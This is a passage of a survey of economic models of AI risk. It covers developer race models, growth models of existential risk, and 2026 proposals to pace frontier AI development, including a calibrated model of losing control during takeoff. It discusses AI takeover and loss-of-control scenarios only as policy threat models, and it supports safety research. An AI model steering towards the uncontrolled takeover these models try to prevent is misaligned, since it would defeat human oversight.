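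A safety improvement may even increase the risk. Suppose the developer also counts a disaster as a loss of 40, on top of the lost earnings. With k = 100, it chooses a performance of 30 and a 30 percent risk. With k = 200, it chooses a performance of 80 and the risk rises to 40 percent, because fear of a disaster now restrains it less. Modeling Cooperation considers an increase in total risk possible in its model but very unlikely in practice, since it requires a safety improvement that works at every level of performance and a particular rule for who wins. A partial offset of the safety gain requires much weaker assumptions and can occur without competition, though competition tends to enlarge it.

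Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, reached similar conclusions about states that race over several periods. In each period a state can deploy a safer version of the technology, deploy a more capable one, or wait until it understands the technology better. In their model, making a dangerous version safer can raise total risk by tempting a state to deploy it. Past some level of safety, further improvements always reduce total risk. That level is lower for bitter rivals because they need less encouragement to deploy the dangerous version.

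Enmity also determines whether a close race is more dangerous than a lopsided one. A state that is far behind, or only mildly hostile, waits unless it catches up. A hostile state that is slightly behind gambles by cutting corners, because it can't win otherwise. Stafford and colleagues compare it to a runner whose only chance of winning is to leave the track.

### Cheaper computing power and larger budgets

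Governments can influence the price of the computing power that developers train on, for instance with taxes or subsidies. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, asked what this does to safety. Firms in their model buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety:

performance p = B × (computing power for performance)<sup>β</sup>

odds of avoiding disaster = A × (computing power for safety)<sup>α</sup> / p<sup>θ</sup>

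A firm's chance of winning is its share of total performance. The exponents α and β determine how quickly safety and performance improve with more computing power, and θ determines how much harder safety gets as performance rises. When θ = 1, the second line is a ratio model that divides the output of safety work by capability.

When firms are identical, a higher price for computing power makes everyone safer if θ is greater than α/β, and less safe if it is smaller. A higher price discourages firms from scaling up, and scaling up raises the risk in the first case but lowers it in the second. For example, let α and β both be 0.5, and start with odds of 9 to 1 in favor of a safe outcome, a 10 percent risk. If θ is 2 and a firm doubles both kinds of spending, the odds fall to 6.4 to 1 and the risk rises to 13.6 percent. If θ is 0.5, the same doubling improves the odds to 10.7 to 1 and cuts the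 risk to 8.5 percent.

Nobody has measured θ for the systems that matter. Jensen and colleagues mention a 2022 study in which, as language models grew, their helpfulness and harmlessness improved at similar rates, but this is weak evidence about catastrophic risk. Jensen and colleagues checked their own claims by solving their race model at many parameter values, but did not prove them in general.

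Less intuitively, they find that if a government makes computing power cheap enough for one firm, the chance of disaster falls to zero, because the rival can no longer compete and the favoured firm can spend on safety. This result assumes a prize of fixed size, so a firm with no competition has no reason to push performance further. A smaller subsidy can raise the risk, because the favoured firm speeds up while the rival stays in the race.

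Subsidizing the more careful firm is not reliably safer either. If that firm is only slightly more careful, the subsidy may frighten its rival into cutting safety by more than the careful firm can offset. Jensen and colleagues found a dependable benefit only when the rival believes that safety is almost free and only the winner can cause the disaster. These subsidies are for computing power, which firms can use as they like. A subsidy restricted to safety might work differently.

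Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model the tradeoff through limited budgets instead of prices: whatever a firm spends on speed, it can't spend on safety. In the model, splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts spending toward speed. AGI then arrives sooner, and the conditional risk (the chance of catastrophe given that somebody builds AGI) goes up.

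They also find a critical market size below which AGI has positive expected value for the firm that builds it. Above that size, the expected value is negative, but firms race anyway. In UChicago Harris (2026), their university's account of the paper, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

Suppose, for illustration, that success is worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the others, that a catastrophe is worth −100 to every firm, and that the chance of catastrophe is 60 percent. A firm's expected payoff is then 40 − 60 = −20 if it builds AGI and −60 if a rival does. Winning is better than losing by 40, because the firm bears the same expected loss from catastrophe either way. Every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI, but no firm can bring that about by leaving the race.

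Larger budgets per firm always bring AGI sooner. Above the same critical market size, they also raise the conditional risk, but in a market with few firms they can lower it. A plausible reason is that a firm with something worth winning spends part of the extra money on protecting it. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. Dziuda also sees value in a public project that puts safety first, and in firms that credibly commit to going slowly, since rivals should respond by slowing down too.

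Neither paper settles whether computing power should be restricted, because the answer depends on the technology in Jensen and colleagues' model and on the number of firms in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model.

### Firms that can watch each other and slow down

In most of these models, each developer decides once. In Fudenberg and Koh's gap model, two firms can change speed at any time and react to each other. A firm's speed ranges from 0 (a pause) to 1 (the maximum), and the safety threshold advances at a speed g between 0 and 1. The hazard is zero while both firms are below the threshold. Once the leading firm passes it, the hazard may jump immediately or grow gradually with the firm's distance past it. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, a firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β.

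Suppose both firms are exactly at the threshold, and the hazard above it is a constant λ. Each can pace, advancing at speed g without risk, or race at speed 1. If both race, each firm's profits grow faster by (1 − g) × (α − β), but each bears the hazard λ. Joint racing is therefore worth more to them than joint pacing when λ is less than this increase in growth. If only one firm slows down, its profit growth falls by (1 − g) × α, which is a larger amount because its rival keeps advancing at full speed.

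These two numbers separate three regions. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, they are 0.5 and 1.

- Below a hazard of 0.5, racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing from the threshold is not.
- From 0.5 to 1, racing and pacing are both equilibria. The firms prefer pacing, but a firm that expects its rival to race whatever happens will race too.
- Above 1, the pacing equilibrium survives and the racing one doesn't, because even a firm whose rival never slows down gains by slowing down for a while.

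When the hazard varies with the gap, Fudenberg and Koh replace λ with an effective hazard, the constant hazard under which racing from the threshold would be worth the same. In one of their middle-region examples, the effective hazard is 0.9. A leader that races from the start earns 0.3448 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3396 for one that slows down until its rival catches up and then races because the rival never stopped.

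In this model, a low hazard makes firms race. The gap then grows forever and the hazard never goes away, so disaster is eventually certain. The firms accept this because they discount distant profits. Even in the pacing equilibrium, the leader keeps racing if capability is already too far above the threshold, because waiting for safety to catch up would cost too much.

Faster safety progress favours pacing, but it doesn't always eliminate the racing equilibrium. If the hazard jumps to a fixed level as soon as capability passes the threshold, the racing equilibrium disappears once the rate of safety progress, g, is close enough to the maximum speed of 1, because the gain from racing shrinks towards zero and the hazard doesn't. But if the hazard starts at zero and rises in proportion to the gap, it shrinks along with the gain, and racing can remain an equilibrium however close g comes to 1.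 For example, a firm that races at speed 1 against safety at 0.99 gets ahead by only 0.01 per unit of time, so the hazard builds up slowly.

Suppose α = 2, β = 1 and the discount rate is 3, as in several of the paper's examples. In the limit, the formulas give a cutoff of 4 for the slope, which is the hazard added by each unit of gap. If the slope is 4 or less, no safety speed below the maximum removes the racing equilibrium. A higher safety speed still postpones disaster. At a slope of 4, raising g from 0.5 to 0.99 moves the time by which disaster is more likely than not from 0.8 to 5.9 units, where one unit is the time a racing firm needs to gain one unit of capability. Firms discount profits that far ahead to almost nothing.

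Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that can hide a new model until they deploy it. During this delay, a firm can race unseen and build a lead that its rival can't erase. With the parameters of the earlier example (g = 0.5) and a constant hazard of 0.9, firms can sustain pacing under their formula only if the delay is at most about 0.61 units of time. At a hazard of 0.6, the limit is about 0.09. Outside evaluators who report on a firm's internal models shorten the delay, which makes pacing easier to sustain.

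Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing more about rivals makes a race more dangerous. In their model, each team makes a single decision, so a team that learns its rival is close can only cut its precautions. When firms can respond over time, the same knowledge can discourage racing, because a firm expects its rivals to notice if it speeds up and to respond.

### One winner, a shared disaster and costly safety

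Much of the danger in the early models comes from assuming a single winner, but firms can race without one. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both firms earn profits until a disaster occurs, and they still race when the hazard is low. The danger does depend on how unequal the prizes are. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) extends Armstrong and colleagues' model by having every firm pledge to donate part of an enormous profit to good causes. The pledge narrows the gap between winning and losing, which has the same effect as lower enmity.

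In the two-team case with e = 1, µ = 1 and public capabilities, the formulas of Bova and colleagues give a risk of 67 percent and an expected payoff of 0.17 for each team. If the winner gives away half the prize, to causes that the teams consider only a fifth as bad as a disaster, the risk falls to 45 percent and each team's expected payoff rises to 0.36. Enforcement is the weak point, since a company that had won such a race might be powerful enough to ignore its pledge.

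All the models also assume that a disaster hurts everyone. That gives rivals a common interest in safety, but no firm can escape harm by being careful or by dropping out. It is less obvious who can cause the disaster. Emery and colleagues allow the losing developer's system to add to the risk, and find that the race becomes more dangerous as its contribution grows. Losers tend to be weaker teams that cut more corners, and each team relies on the others' precautions. No developer can withdraw in their model. If one could, the risk from losing systems would give it a reason to do so, because its entry would add a new source of risk instead of only changing who wins.

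The assumption that safety slows development is the most open to doubt. Jensen and colleagues point out that hardly anyone would buy a self-driving car that wasn't safe. Where customers avoid unsafe products, competition for sales pushes firms towards safety, and θ can be low or even negative. This effect is more plausible for failures that customers notice early than for a failure that first appears as a catastrophe.

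In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms spend nothing on safety. The safety threshold advances at speed g whatever they do, so they can only wait for it. If safety researchers need frontier models to learn from, a pause would also slow the threshold. If it advanced at half the usual speed, firms would have to wait twice as long and would face more hazard, so pausing would be less attractive than it is in the model.

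### Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma

People often defend racing by describing it as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by building, whether or not the other builds, even though both would prefer that neither did. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that an arms control agreement on superintelligence would be unstable because breaking out of it would be too easy and too tempting. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an August 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, disputes that the race has the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma.

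The essay gives a value of zero to a world where nobody builds. A side that builds an aligned superintelligence gains W, and the other side loses the same amount. If the builder loses control, both get the much worse payoff D. If both build, each has an equal chance of being first. Let q be the chance that the builder loses control. Building against a rival that has paused then pays only if (1 − q) × W is greater than q × |D|, which means that q is below

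W / (W + |D|).

If doom is as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50 percent. The threshold falls to 10 percent if doom is nine times as bad, and to 1 percent if doom is 99 times as bad. Above the threshold, the game is a stag hunt, in which each side wants to match the other's choice to pause or build. An agreement to pause then requires each side to be assured that the other is complying, but neither would gain by breaking it while the other complies. The threshold does not depend on how bad losing the race would be, although the fear of losing drives the usual argument.

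One reader objected that winning might be as good as doom is bad, for example to a leader who hopes superintelligence would save him from ageing and death. That would raise the threshold to 50 percent. A more serious problem is that q is the same whether one side builds or both do. The race models in this section assume that competition makes developers less careful, so q should be lower for a side that builds alone and can take its time.

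The difference can restore the dilemma. Let W be 10 and D be −90, which puts the essay's threshold at 10 percent.

| Chance of losing control | Build alone | Both pause | Both build | Pause while the other builds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, alone or racing | 5 | 0 | −4.5 | −14 |
| 12%, alone or racing | −2 | 0 | −10.8 | −19.6 |
| 5% alone, 12% racing | 5 | 0 | −10.8 | −14 |

The first row is a prisoner's dilemma and the second is a stag hunt. In the third row the danger of a race is above the threshold, but building alone is tempting again, so the game is once more a prisoner's dilemma. If racing raised the danger to 20 percent, both building would give each side −18, which is worse than holding back while the other builds. The game would then be chicken, where each side wants to build but would hold back if it were sure that the other would build. The risk to compare with the threshold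 is therefore the one a developer would run without a rival, which may be much lower than the probabilities of doom that company leaders quote for the world as it is.

The essay also assumes that a side that pauses can trust the other to do the same, and it calls verification and assurance the hard part. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, whether a firm gains by racing can depend on whether it can hide its progress from its rival. With their example parameters (g = 0.5) and a constant hazard of 0.9, a firm that races against a rival that never reacts earns 0.417 per unit of initial profit, more than the 0.4 it gets from joint pacing. If the rival notices at once and races too, the firm earns only 0.345.

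## Growth models and the value of speed

In race models, rival developers decide how much safety to give up. In growth models, a whole society makes a similar choice over decades or centuries, dividing its workers and researchers each year between the goods people consume and the goods that keep them safe. Economists use these models to study danger from technology in general, including nuclear weapons, engineered pandemics and AI. One conclusion is that faster progress can make a catastrophe less likely.

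### A hazard that rises with consumption

The basic formula comes from the 2019 draft of *Existential Risk and Growth*, which Aschenbrenner wrote alone:

hazard rate = k × (consumption)<sup>ε</sup> / (safety goods)<sup>β</sup>

Consumption raises the hazard because higher consumption may bring more emissions, more powerful AI and more dangerous biotechnology. Safety goods range from locks on nuclear weapons to protective equipment in laboratories. Consumption and safety goods are both measured as totals rather than per person, because the danger from an engineered virus depends on how much hazardous biotechnology exists, not on population size. The exponent ε is the percentage by which the hazard rises when consumption grows by 1 percent. The exponent β is the percentage by which the hazard falls when safety goods grow by 1 percent, and k is a constant.

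This is a ratio model only if ε equals β, which Aschenbrenner calls a "knife-edge" assumption. Doubling both consumption and safety goods multiplies the hazard by 2<sup>ε−β</sup>, which he calls the scale effect. His simulation sets ε to 0.4 and β to 0.3, so doubling both raises the hazard by 7 percent. With these values, safety goods have to grow a third faster than consumption to keep the hazard constant.

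If the hazard falls by a constant percentage each year, the cumulative hazard stays finite and long-run survival is possible. With Aschenbrenner's exponents, if consumption grows 3 percent a year and safety goods grow 5 percent, the hazard falls by 0.3 percent a year (0.4 × 3 − 0.3 × 5 = −0.3). If the hazard starts at 0.1 percent a year, the cumulative hazard is about 0.33 and the chance of long-run survival is 72 percent. If safety goods grow only 4 percent a year, the hazard stays constant and catastrophe is certain in the long run.

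If a society keeps a fixed share of its workers and scientists in safety, both kinds of goods end up growing at the same rate. How the hazard changes then depends on the scale effect. If ε is smaller than β, the hazard falls to zero and the society can survive without raising that share. If ε is larger, the hazard grows without limit, so the share has to rise.

Even a rising share of people working on safety may not stop the hazard from growing. New ideas let output per person grow in the long run, and Aschenbrenner cites estimates that each 1 percent of population growth sustains between 0.5 and 2 percent growth in output per person. If (ε − β)/β is greater than this number, the hazard keeps rising even when almost everybody works on safety. In his simulation, (ε − β)/β is one third, which is below even the lowest estimate. If the lowest estimate is right, an ε of 0.75 and a β slightly below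 0.5 would make catastrophe inevitable.

Nobody has measured either exponent. Aschenbrenner thinks ε is probably larger than β, because technological danger seems to have grown over the past century even though the share of output spent on safety seems to have grown too. He says he found no good data on safety spending. He also treats nuclear weapons, climate change and AI as one danger with one pair of exponents.

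### Why a richer society may buy more safety

Aschenbrenner's main idea is that people become less willing to risk their lives for extra consumption as they get richer. Economists describe this with a number γ, the percentage by which the value of one more unit of consumption falls when consumption rises by 1 percent. If γ is 1.5, doubling everyone's consumption reduces the benefit of another 1 percent rise by about 30 percent. The value of staying alive does not fall, so a planner will accept less danger for the same percentage gain in consumption.

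Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulated this in the 2024 version of the paper. Technology grows 2 percent a year, and a planner chooses the share x of potential output that people consume, with the rest going to safety. The hazard is proportional to technology × x², so if technology doubles and consumption stays the same, x halves and so does the hazard. The simulation starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. At first the planner spends nothing on safety, and the hazard rises 2 percent a year. It reaches 0.1 percent a year today and starts to fall about 25 years from now. The chance of long-run survival is 65 percent, but this is not a forecast, because Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose the 0.1 percent to match a widely cited figure.

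They call this rise and fall an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the environmental Kuznets curve, in which pollution rises and then falls as a country develops. If γ is greater than 1, as most empirical estimates suggest, survival is possible at any positive discount rate, so the planner does not need to care much about the distant future. If γ is less than 1, the hazard settles at a constant level above zero. If γ is exactly 1, the hazard falls towards zero, but too slowly for survival.

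Some evidence suggests that rich countries are shifting resources to safety. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) cites the rising share of research spending that goes to health, the growing cost of complying with health, safety and environmental rules since 1970, and the sharp rise in research on alternative energy. But much of this spending protects the people who pay for it. Preventing a global catastrophe protects everyone, including people who pay nothing, so countries may spend too little on it however rich they become.

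### When faster growth lowers the total risk

If the hazard depends only on the level of technology, the total risk from passing through a level is the hazard at that level multiplied by the time spent there. A society that advances twice as fast would therefore spend half as long at each level and face half the risk, even though it would reach the more dangerous levels sooner. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, a sudden jump that skips the next ten years of progress raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points.

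Under this assumption, speed can't do harm in the long run. If the hazard never falls fast enough, catastrophe is certain at any speed, although faster growth may bring it sooner. If the hazard does fall fast enough, faster growth brings the safe period sooner. If growth stops, catastrophe is eventually certain, because the hazard stays above zero forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard might be lower, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

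The planner's response strengthens the argument in two ways. Faster growth sooner makes society rich enough to spend heavily on safety. The prospect of a richer future also gives the planner more to lose, which is a reason to be more careful now.

The newer version of the paper, from December 2025, is about the growth rate that minimises risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner criticise earlier work for assuming that stagnation is perfectly safe. If a risky technology already exists, growth can reduce the danger by speeding up technical solutions as well as by making people willing to pay for safety. They conclude that the safest rate may easily be high. Below that rate, faster growth raises consumption and lowers cumulative risk.

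The result changes if acceleration is itself dangerous. In the 2024 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the hazard rise with the speed of progress raised to a power ζ (zeta). If nobody adjusts safety policy, the effect of doubling the speed depends on this power:

- At ζ = 0, all danger is state hazard, which accrues with time, and doubling the speed halves the total.
- At ζ = 1, all danger is step hazard, which accrues with progress, and the total doesn't change.
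- At ζ = 2, doubling the speed doubles the total, perhaps because simultaneous experiments are harder to control.

When the two kinds of danger occur together, there can be a safest speed. Suppose state hazard and the hazard from advancing each add up to 0.4, with ζ = 2 for the latter. Doubling the speed halves the state hazard to 0.2 but doubles the hazard from advancing to 0.8, so the total rises from 0.8 to 1.0. Halving the speed also gives 1.0. The original speed is the safest in this example. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary on a business site, quotes a passage from the December version implying that when hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation, the safest growth rate may be finite but stays positive as long as there is any state risk.

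Once an optimal planner has begun to sacrifice consumption for safety, a brief acceleration lowers risk even when ζ is above 1, as long as ζ is less than 1 + β/(γ − 1), where β is now the exponent on x. With β at 2 and γ at 1.5, the limit is 5. Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that this result relies on safety measures that cover many experiments at once. For example, testing wastewater for new viruses protects against every laboratory in the area and costs no more when several experiments run together, whereas protective equipment has to be bought for each laboratory.

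Bad policy can also overturn the result. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's conclusion is strongest when policy balances safety against consumption. They say slowing technology lowers cumulative risk only if policy fails severely and for a long time. They cite Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that actual policy is far from optimal even for people who discount the future at ordinary rates.

2PM concludes that caution should lie in steering, "not in braking". Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper supports only part of this. It is about speeding up technology as a whole, which helps partly because society sooner becomes rich enough to regulate dangerous technologies strictly. They say explicitly that their argument is not a case against regulating the use of risky technologies.

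### Speeding up everything, capability or safety

People can speed up everything, only capability, or only safety. The growth argument is mostly about speeding up everything. Some illustrative numbers show how much the distinction matters.

Suppose the path to some advanced technology carries a cumulative state hazard of 0.4 and a step hazard of 0.4. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−0.8), or 55 percent. Doubling all speeds halves the time at each level, which cuts state hazard to 0.2 and leaves step hazard at 0.4. The probability falls to 45 percent.

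Suppose that safety work multiplies both hazards by an average factor of exp(−1), or 0.37. If capability and safety work both run twice as fast, safety knowledge at each level of capability is unchanged, and so is the factor. But some safety work depends on calendar time, because people need years to think a problem through or governments need years to set up inspections. If all of it does, doubling the speed of capability alone halves the safety knowledge at each level, and the factor rises to exp(−0.5), or 0.61. If the speed of safety work alone doubles, the factor falls to exp(−2), or 0.14.

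| What doubles in speed | State hazard | Step hazard | Protection factor | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.37 | 25% |
| Everything | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.37 | 20% |
| Capability alone | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.61 | 31% |
| Safety alone | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.14 | 10% |

Speeding up everything reduces the risk modestly, and speeding up capability alone increases it. Speeding up safety alone reduces the risk most, at least if developers don't respond by building something more dangerous.

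Many real cases lie between the second and third rows, because safety researchers also learn from more capable systems. Suppose a fraction f of safety learning comes from reaching new levels of capability and the rest depends on calendar time. If capability grows twice as fast, the exponent in the protection factor falls from 1 to 0.5 + 0.5f. Risk then falls only if f is more than about 0.42. With these numbers, two people could disagree about accelerating AI just because one thinks f is 0.3 and the other thinks it is 0.6.

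Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that their result requires balanced acceleration, since speeding up technology while safety improves on a fixed schedule can make catastrophe certain. Clancy gives the more concrete example of a philanthropist whose grants make scientific institutions more effective, which brings forward a discovery that lets individuals engineer new bioweapons. The grants do not speed up AI, which has been developing separately and might have supplied defences in time had the discovery come later.

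### How much risk to accept and how much to spend

The Stanford economist Chad Jones studied how much danger a society should accept in exchange for growth. His 2016 model treats research as Russian roulette, where each new technology carries some chance of disaster. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that speed has no effect on the risk in this model or in Jones's 2024 model of AI, because a fast society and a slow one develop the same number of risky technologies. The decision that matters is when to stop, and if γ is greater than 1, the planner stops at some finite level of technology.

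According to *AI acceleration*, a newsletter essay that itself favours faster progress, Jones concludes that most people should be very cautious about advancing AI for economic benefits alone, and that even infinite wealth might not justify risking extinction. A simplified calculation, using illustrative numbers that are not Jones's, shows why. Suppose a year of life is worth four times what a person consumes in a year, the present-day ratio in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation. If γ is 2, raising consumption without limit increases the value of that year from 4 to only 5. A person should then accept a one-off risk of death p only if (1 − p) × 5 is at least 4, so p can be at most 20 percent. If γ is 3, the maximum is 11 percent. If γ is 1, the value of extra consumption has no ceiling, and enough wealth would justify almost any risk.

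Longer lives are an exception in Jones's analysis because the years gained directly offset the years that could be lost. Someone with 40 years left who would gain another 40 from AI, at the same standard of living, could rationally accept an extinction risk of up to 50 percent. This calculation covers only people alive now. Extinction would also prevent all later generations from existing, so anyone who gives weight to them should accept much less risk.

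Jones turned to spending in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025). With the same illustrative values of 40 remaining years of life, each worth four years of consumption, a 1 percent risk of death is equivalent to losing 1.6 years of consumption. Spread over 20 years, that is 8 percent of consumption a year, which is the most it would be worth paying to eliminate the risk. If the money could only halve the risk, the maximum would be 4 percent.

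Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask how much a benevolent planner would pay to avoid extinction after AI systems take over the economy's key decisions. They find that even a low probability of extinction justifies large investments in AI safety, and that the planner may prefer not to build such systems if the risk can't be reduced to zero. If the benefits of consumption have no upper limit, the planner may choose to build them despite the risk, but would still pay a lot to reduce it. The paper estimates what reducing the risk is worth, but not how much a given safety budget would reduce it.

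Growiec and Prettner include scenarios where the danger builds up in the background and extinction comes later. How fast the danger builds up affects how much safety is enough. In Aschenbrenner's formula, the hazard rises as a power of consumption, but it might instead rise only with the logarithm of consumption, or level off at some maximum. In both of these cases, a growing economy without more safety would still face certain catastrophe in the long run. But if either hazard were divided by a quantity of safety goods that grew by any constant percentage a year, the cumulative hazard would be finite. Spending a fixed share of resources on safety, which fails under Aschenbrenner's preferred exponents, would then be enough.

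Clancy asks whether the benefits of faster science outweigh the danger from engineered pathogens. In his preferred model, a dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year. If civilisation is not at risk, new dangers would have to raise the annual death rate by about 0.15 percentage points to cancel the benefits. The best forecasts he found are well below that. They come from a tournament in which subject experts and superforecasters (generalists with a strong record of prediction) debated each other.

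The risk of extinction makes the answer much less certain. Clancy estimates that the experts' forecasts in the tournament imply an annual extinction risk 140 times as high as the superforecasters' do. In one version of his model, someone who trusts the experts and values the long-run future at more than 100 years of present welfare should not want faster science. Someone who trusts the superforecasters would need to value the future far more highly to reach the same conclusion. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters. He leaves AI out of the analysis, partly because large companies, rather than the academic institutions he studies, drive its progress.

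### Whether these models carry over to AI

Growth models usually describe economies that change by a few percent a year. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, the hazard starts to fall once technology is about 65 percent above today's level, which takes 25 years. In the long run the hazard declines by roughly 0.4 percent a year, and at that rate it takes about 170 years to halve. The charts in Aschenbrenner's 2019 draft cover 1,600 years.

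AI capability may advance much faster than the economy grows. Gan uses an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that at full speed AI would take 18 months to go from fully automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts at nearly all intellectual work. He assumes that a leading lab's computing power grows eightfold in that time. Over the same 18 months, an economy growing 2 percent a year would become only 3 percent richer.

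AI might also make people richer faster. Growiec and Prettner expect that economic growth could rise towards 20 or 30 percent a year, the historical pace of improvement in computing hardware, but only after machines could do all valuable work. By then, much of the danger might have passed or already caused harm. Even if output grew at 30 percent a year from the first day, it would be 48 percent higher after 18 months, still short of the simulation's turning point. The simulation's parameters are not estimates for AI, and policy could respond more steeply to wealth, but it would have to respond many times faster than it does in the model.

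However, society need not become rich before it becomes more careful. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's planner becomes more careful as soon as it expects faster growth, and a government that expected an AI boom could likewise tax or borrow to pay for safety in advance. This is the best reason to think that the Kuznets curve might apply to AI. But it requires a government that foresees the danger and can act on it within months, and safety research that money can speed up. More money would not much shorten the strands of serial work that Soares describes.

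A single planner is also a poor description of AI development. Rival companies and states choose the speed, and the race models suggest they may accept risks they would all prefer to avoid. A richer public may want more safety but have no way to make developers provide it.

The philosopher David Thorstad's objection, described in *Summary: High risk, low reward*, is different. Aschenbrenner's early model ties danger to consumption, but the most worrying risks plausibly come from the growth of technology. Without the link to consumption, the model gives no strong reason to expect a richer society to become safer. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 3* partly defends the model by suggesting that risk may depend on what people produce, since knowing how to make nuclear weapons is fairly safe if nobody builds them. This defence is weaker for AI, because researchers have to build and run a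 powerful system to study it, and the system may be dangerous before anyone sells it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's later model answers part of the objection by making the hazard depend directly on technology, although consuming less still reduces the hazard.

The argument for speed is about accelerating technology as a whole, while training a larger AI model is closer to speeding up capability alone. If AI systems came to do most research, including safety research, training a larger model might resemble a general acceleration, but only if AI also sped up the slow parts of safety work, such as long-running tests and agreements between governments.

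## Calibrated models of slowing down a frontier developer

Growth models describe decades of technological progress as a whole. The main policy proposals of 2026 concern a much shorter period, in which a handful of companies may build AI that outperforms people at most work. Gan's model covers that period, tracking one developer's computing power (compute) and estimating how much risk a given delay would remove.

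### The pacing proposals

Amodei thinks calls to pause AI made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the extra time well. The models of that year could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so researchers could have learned little from them about how a dangerous system fails. He thinks researchers can learn a lot about this from today's models. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, he wants developers to spend the extra time on alignment, interpretability, better tests, and operational work such as monitoring.

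Amodei's September plan has three steps. Each company gives outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments try to coordinate with authoritarian states. In November, he again rejected a pause but proposed a speed limit that would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months.

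Lifland belongs to the AI Futures Project, which had published its own proposals in August. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) lists four options, which Gan summarises with the group's example numbers:

- a temporary pause in which all compute serves customers
- minimum shares of compute, such as 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for published safety research, which leave at most 5 percent for capability research
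- a lag, under which capability researchers may use only models that are at least nine months old
- a cap on risk, such as 1 percent existential risk per company per month, as judged by outside assessors.

In November, two of the group's members, Larsen and Dean (2026), worked out a simpler version of the compute shares in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. Their example company spends 64 percent of its compute on capability research and 19 percent on serving customers. They roughly estimate that capping capability research at 15 percent from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, the period when AI rapidly speeds up its own development, by a year. They think this would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to set up something more durable.

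Lifland doubts that the extra year or two Amodei hopes for would be enough. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, which is longer than the American lead over China allows, and would therefore require an international agreement. They disagree mainly about how much a year of research would improve safety.

Slowing down has support inside and outside the AI companies. IFP, a think tank, identifies three claims in the July letter from AI company employees: that the companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would be dangerous, and that it would be good to have the option of pacing development. The letter doesn't show what share of employees agree, because those who disagreed did not sign, and employees who want the option may not want to use it now. 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* reports that 67 percent of Americans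 think AI is advancing too quickly and 2 percent think it is advancing too slowly. Four in five want to keep safety rules even if they slow development.

### Gan's model, block by block

Gan models one leading lab during the takeoff period, which runs from fully automated software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts. Capability, F, rises from 0 to 1 over this period, which lasts 18 months at full speed.

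The lab's compute, K, doubles every six months whatever the regulator does. At full speed, 50 percent goes to capability research, 5 percent to safety research, and 45 percent to customers. Capability grows at the rate

dF/dt = φ(F) × √(x × K),

where x is the share of compute for capability research. Quadrupling research compute doubles the speed. The factor φ(F) rises tenfold over the period, because stronger models help more with research. Progress is therefore slow at first and very fast at the end. The lab needs about 15 months for the first half of the capability scale and 3 months for the second.

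Safety knowledge, S, grows at the rate

dS/dt = σ × y(s),

where s is the share of compute for safety research. The multiplier y is 1 at the usual share of 5 percent and 2.74 if the lab does nothing but safety research. In the main scenario σ is 0.086, so a month of research at the usual share removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard.

These quantities enter the hazard rate introduced earlier:

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × exp(−S).

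The state part is a ratio of danger to protection, h(F)/exp(S). In the scenario, h(F) rises 1,200-fold, from 0.00235 to 2.82 per month, while protection at full speed rises only 4.7-fold. The ratio therefore rises about 255-fold in 18 months.

At full speed, the total risk of losing control of AI is 75 percent. Three quarters of the cumulative hazard falls in the last three months, when the hazard rate rises to 1.20 per month. Gan assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff period, for example because an expert-level AI that is still under control can help align its successors. If the danger continues after that, late safety work is worth more than the main scenario implies.

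### When a month of waiting pays

Waiting lets people learn, but they have to live with the current model in the meantime. A month of waiting pays when the later hazard removed by what people learn exceeds the hazard they endure while they wait. Gan writes the net benefit as

value of a month = m × A − w.

Here m is the safety knowledge gained in a month, A is the cumulative hazard still ahead, and w is the current model's state hazard per month. A small gain m removes about a fraction m of A, which gives the first term. A pause has no step hazard, so each month of it adds only w.

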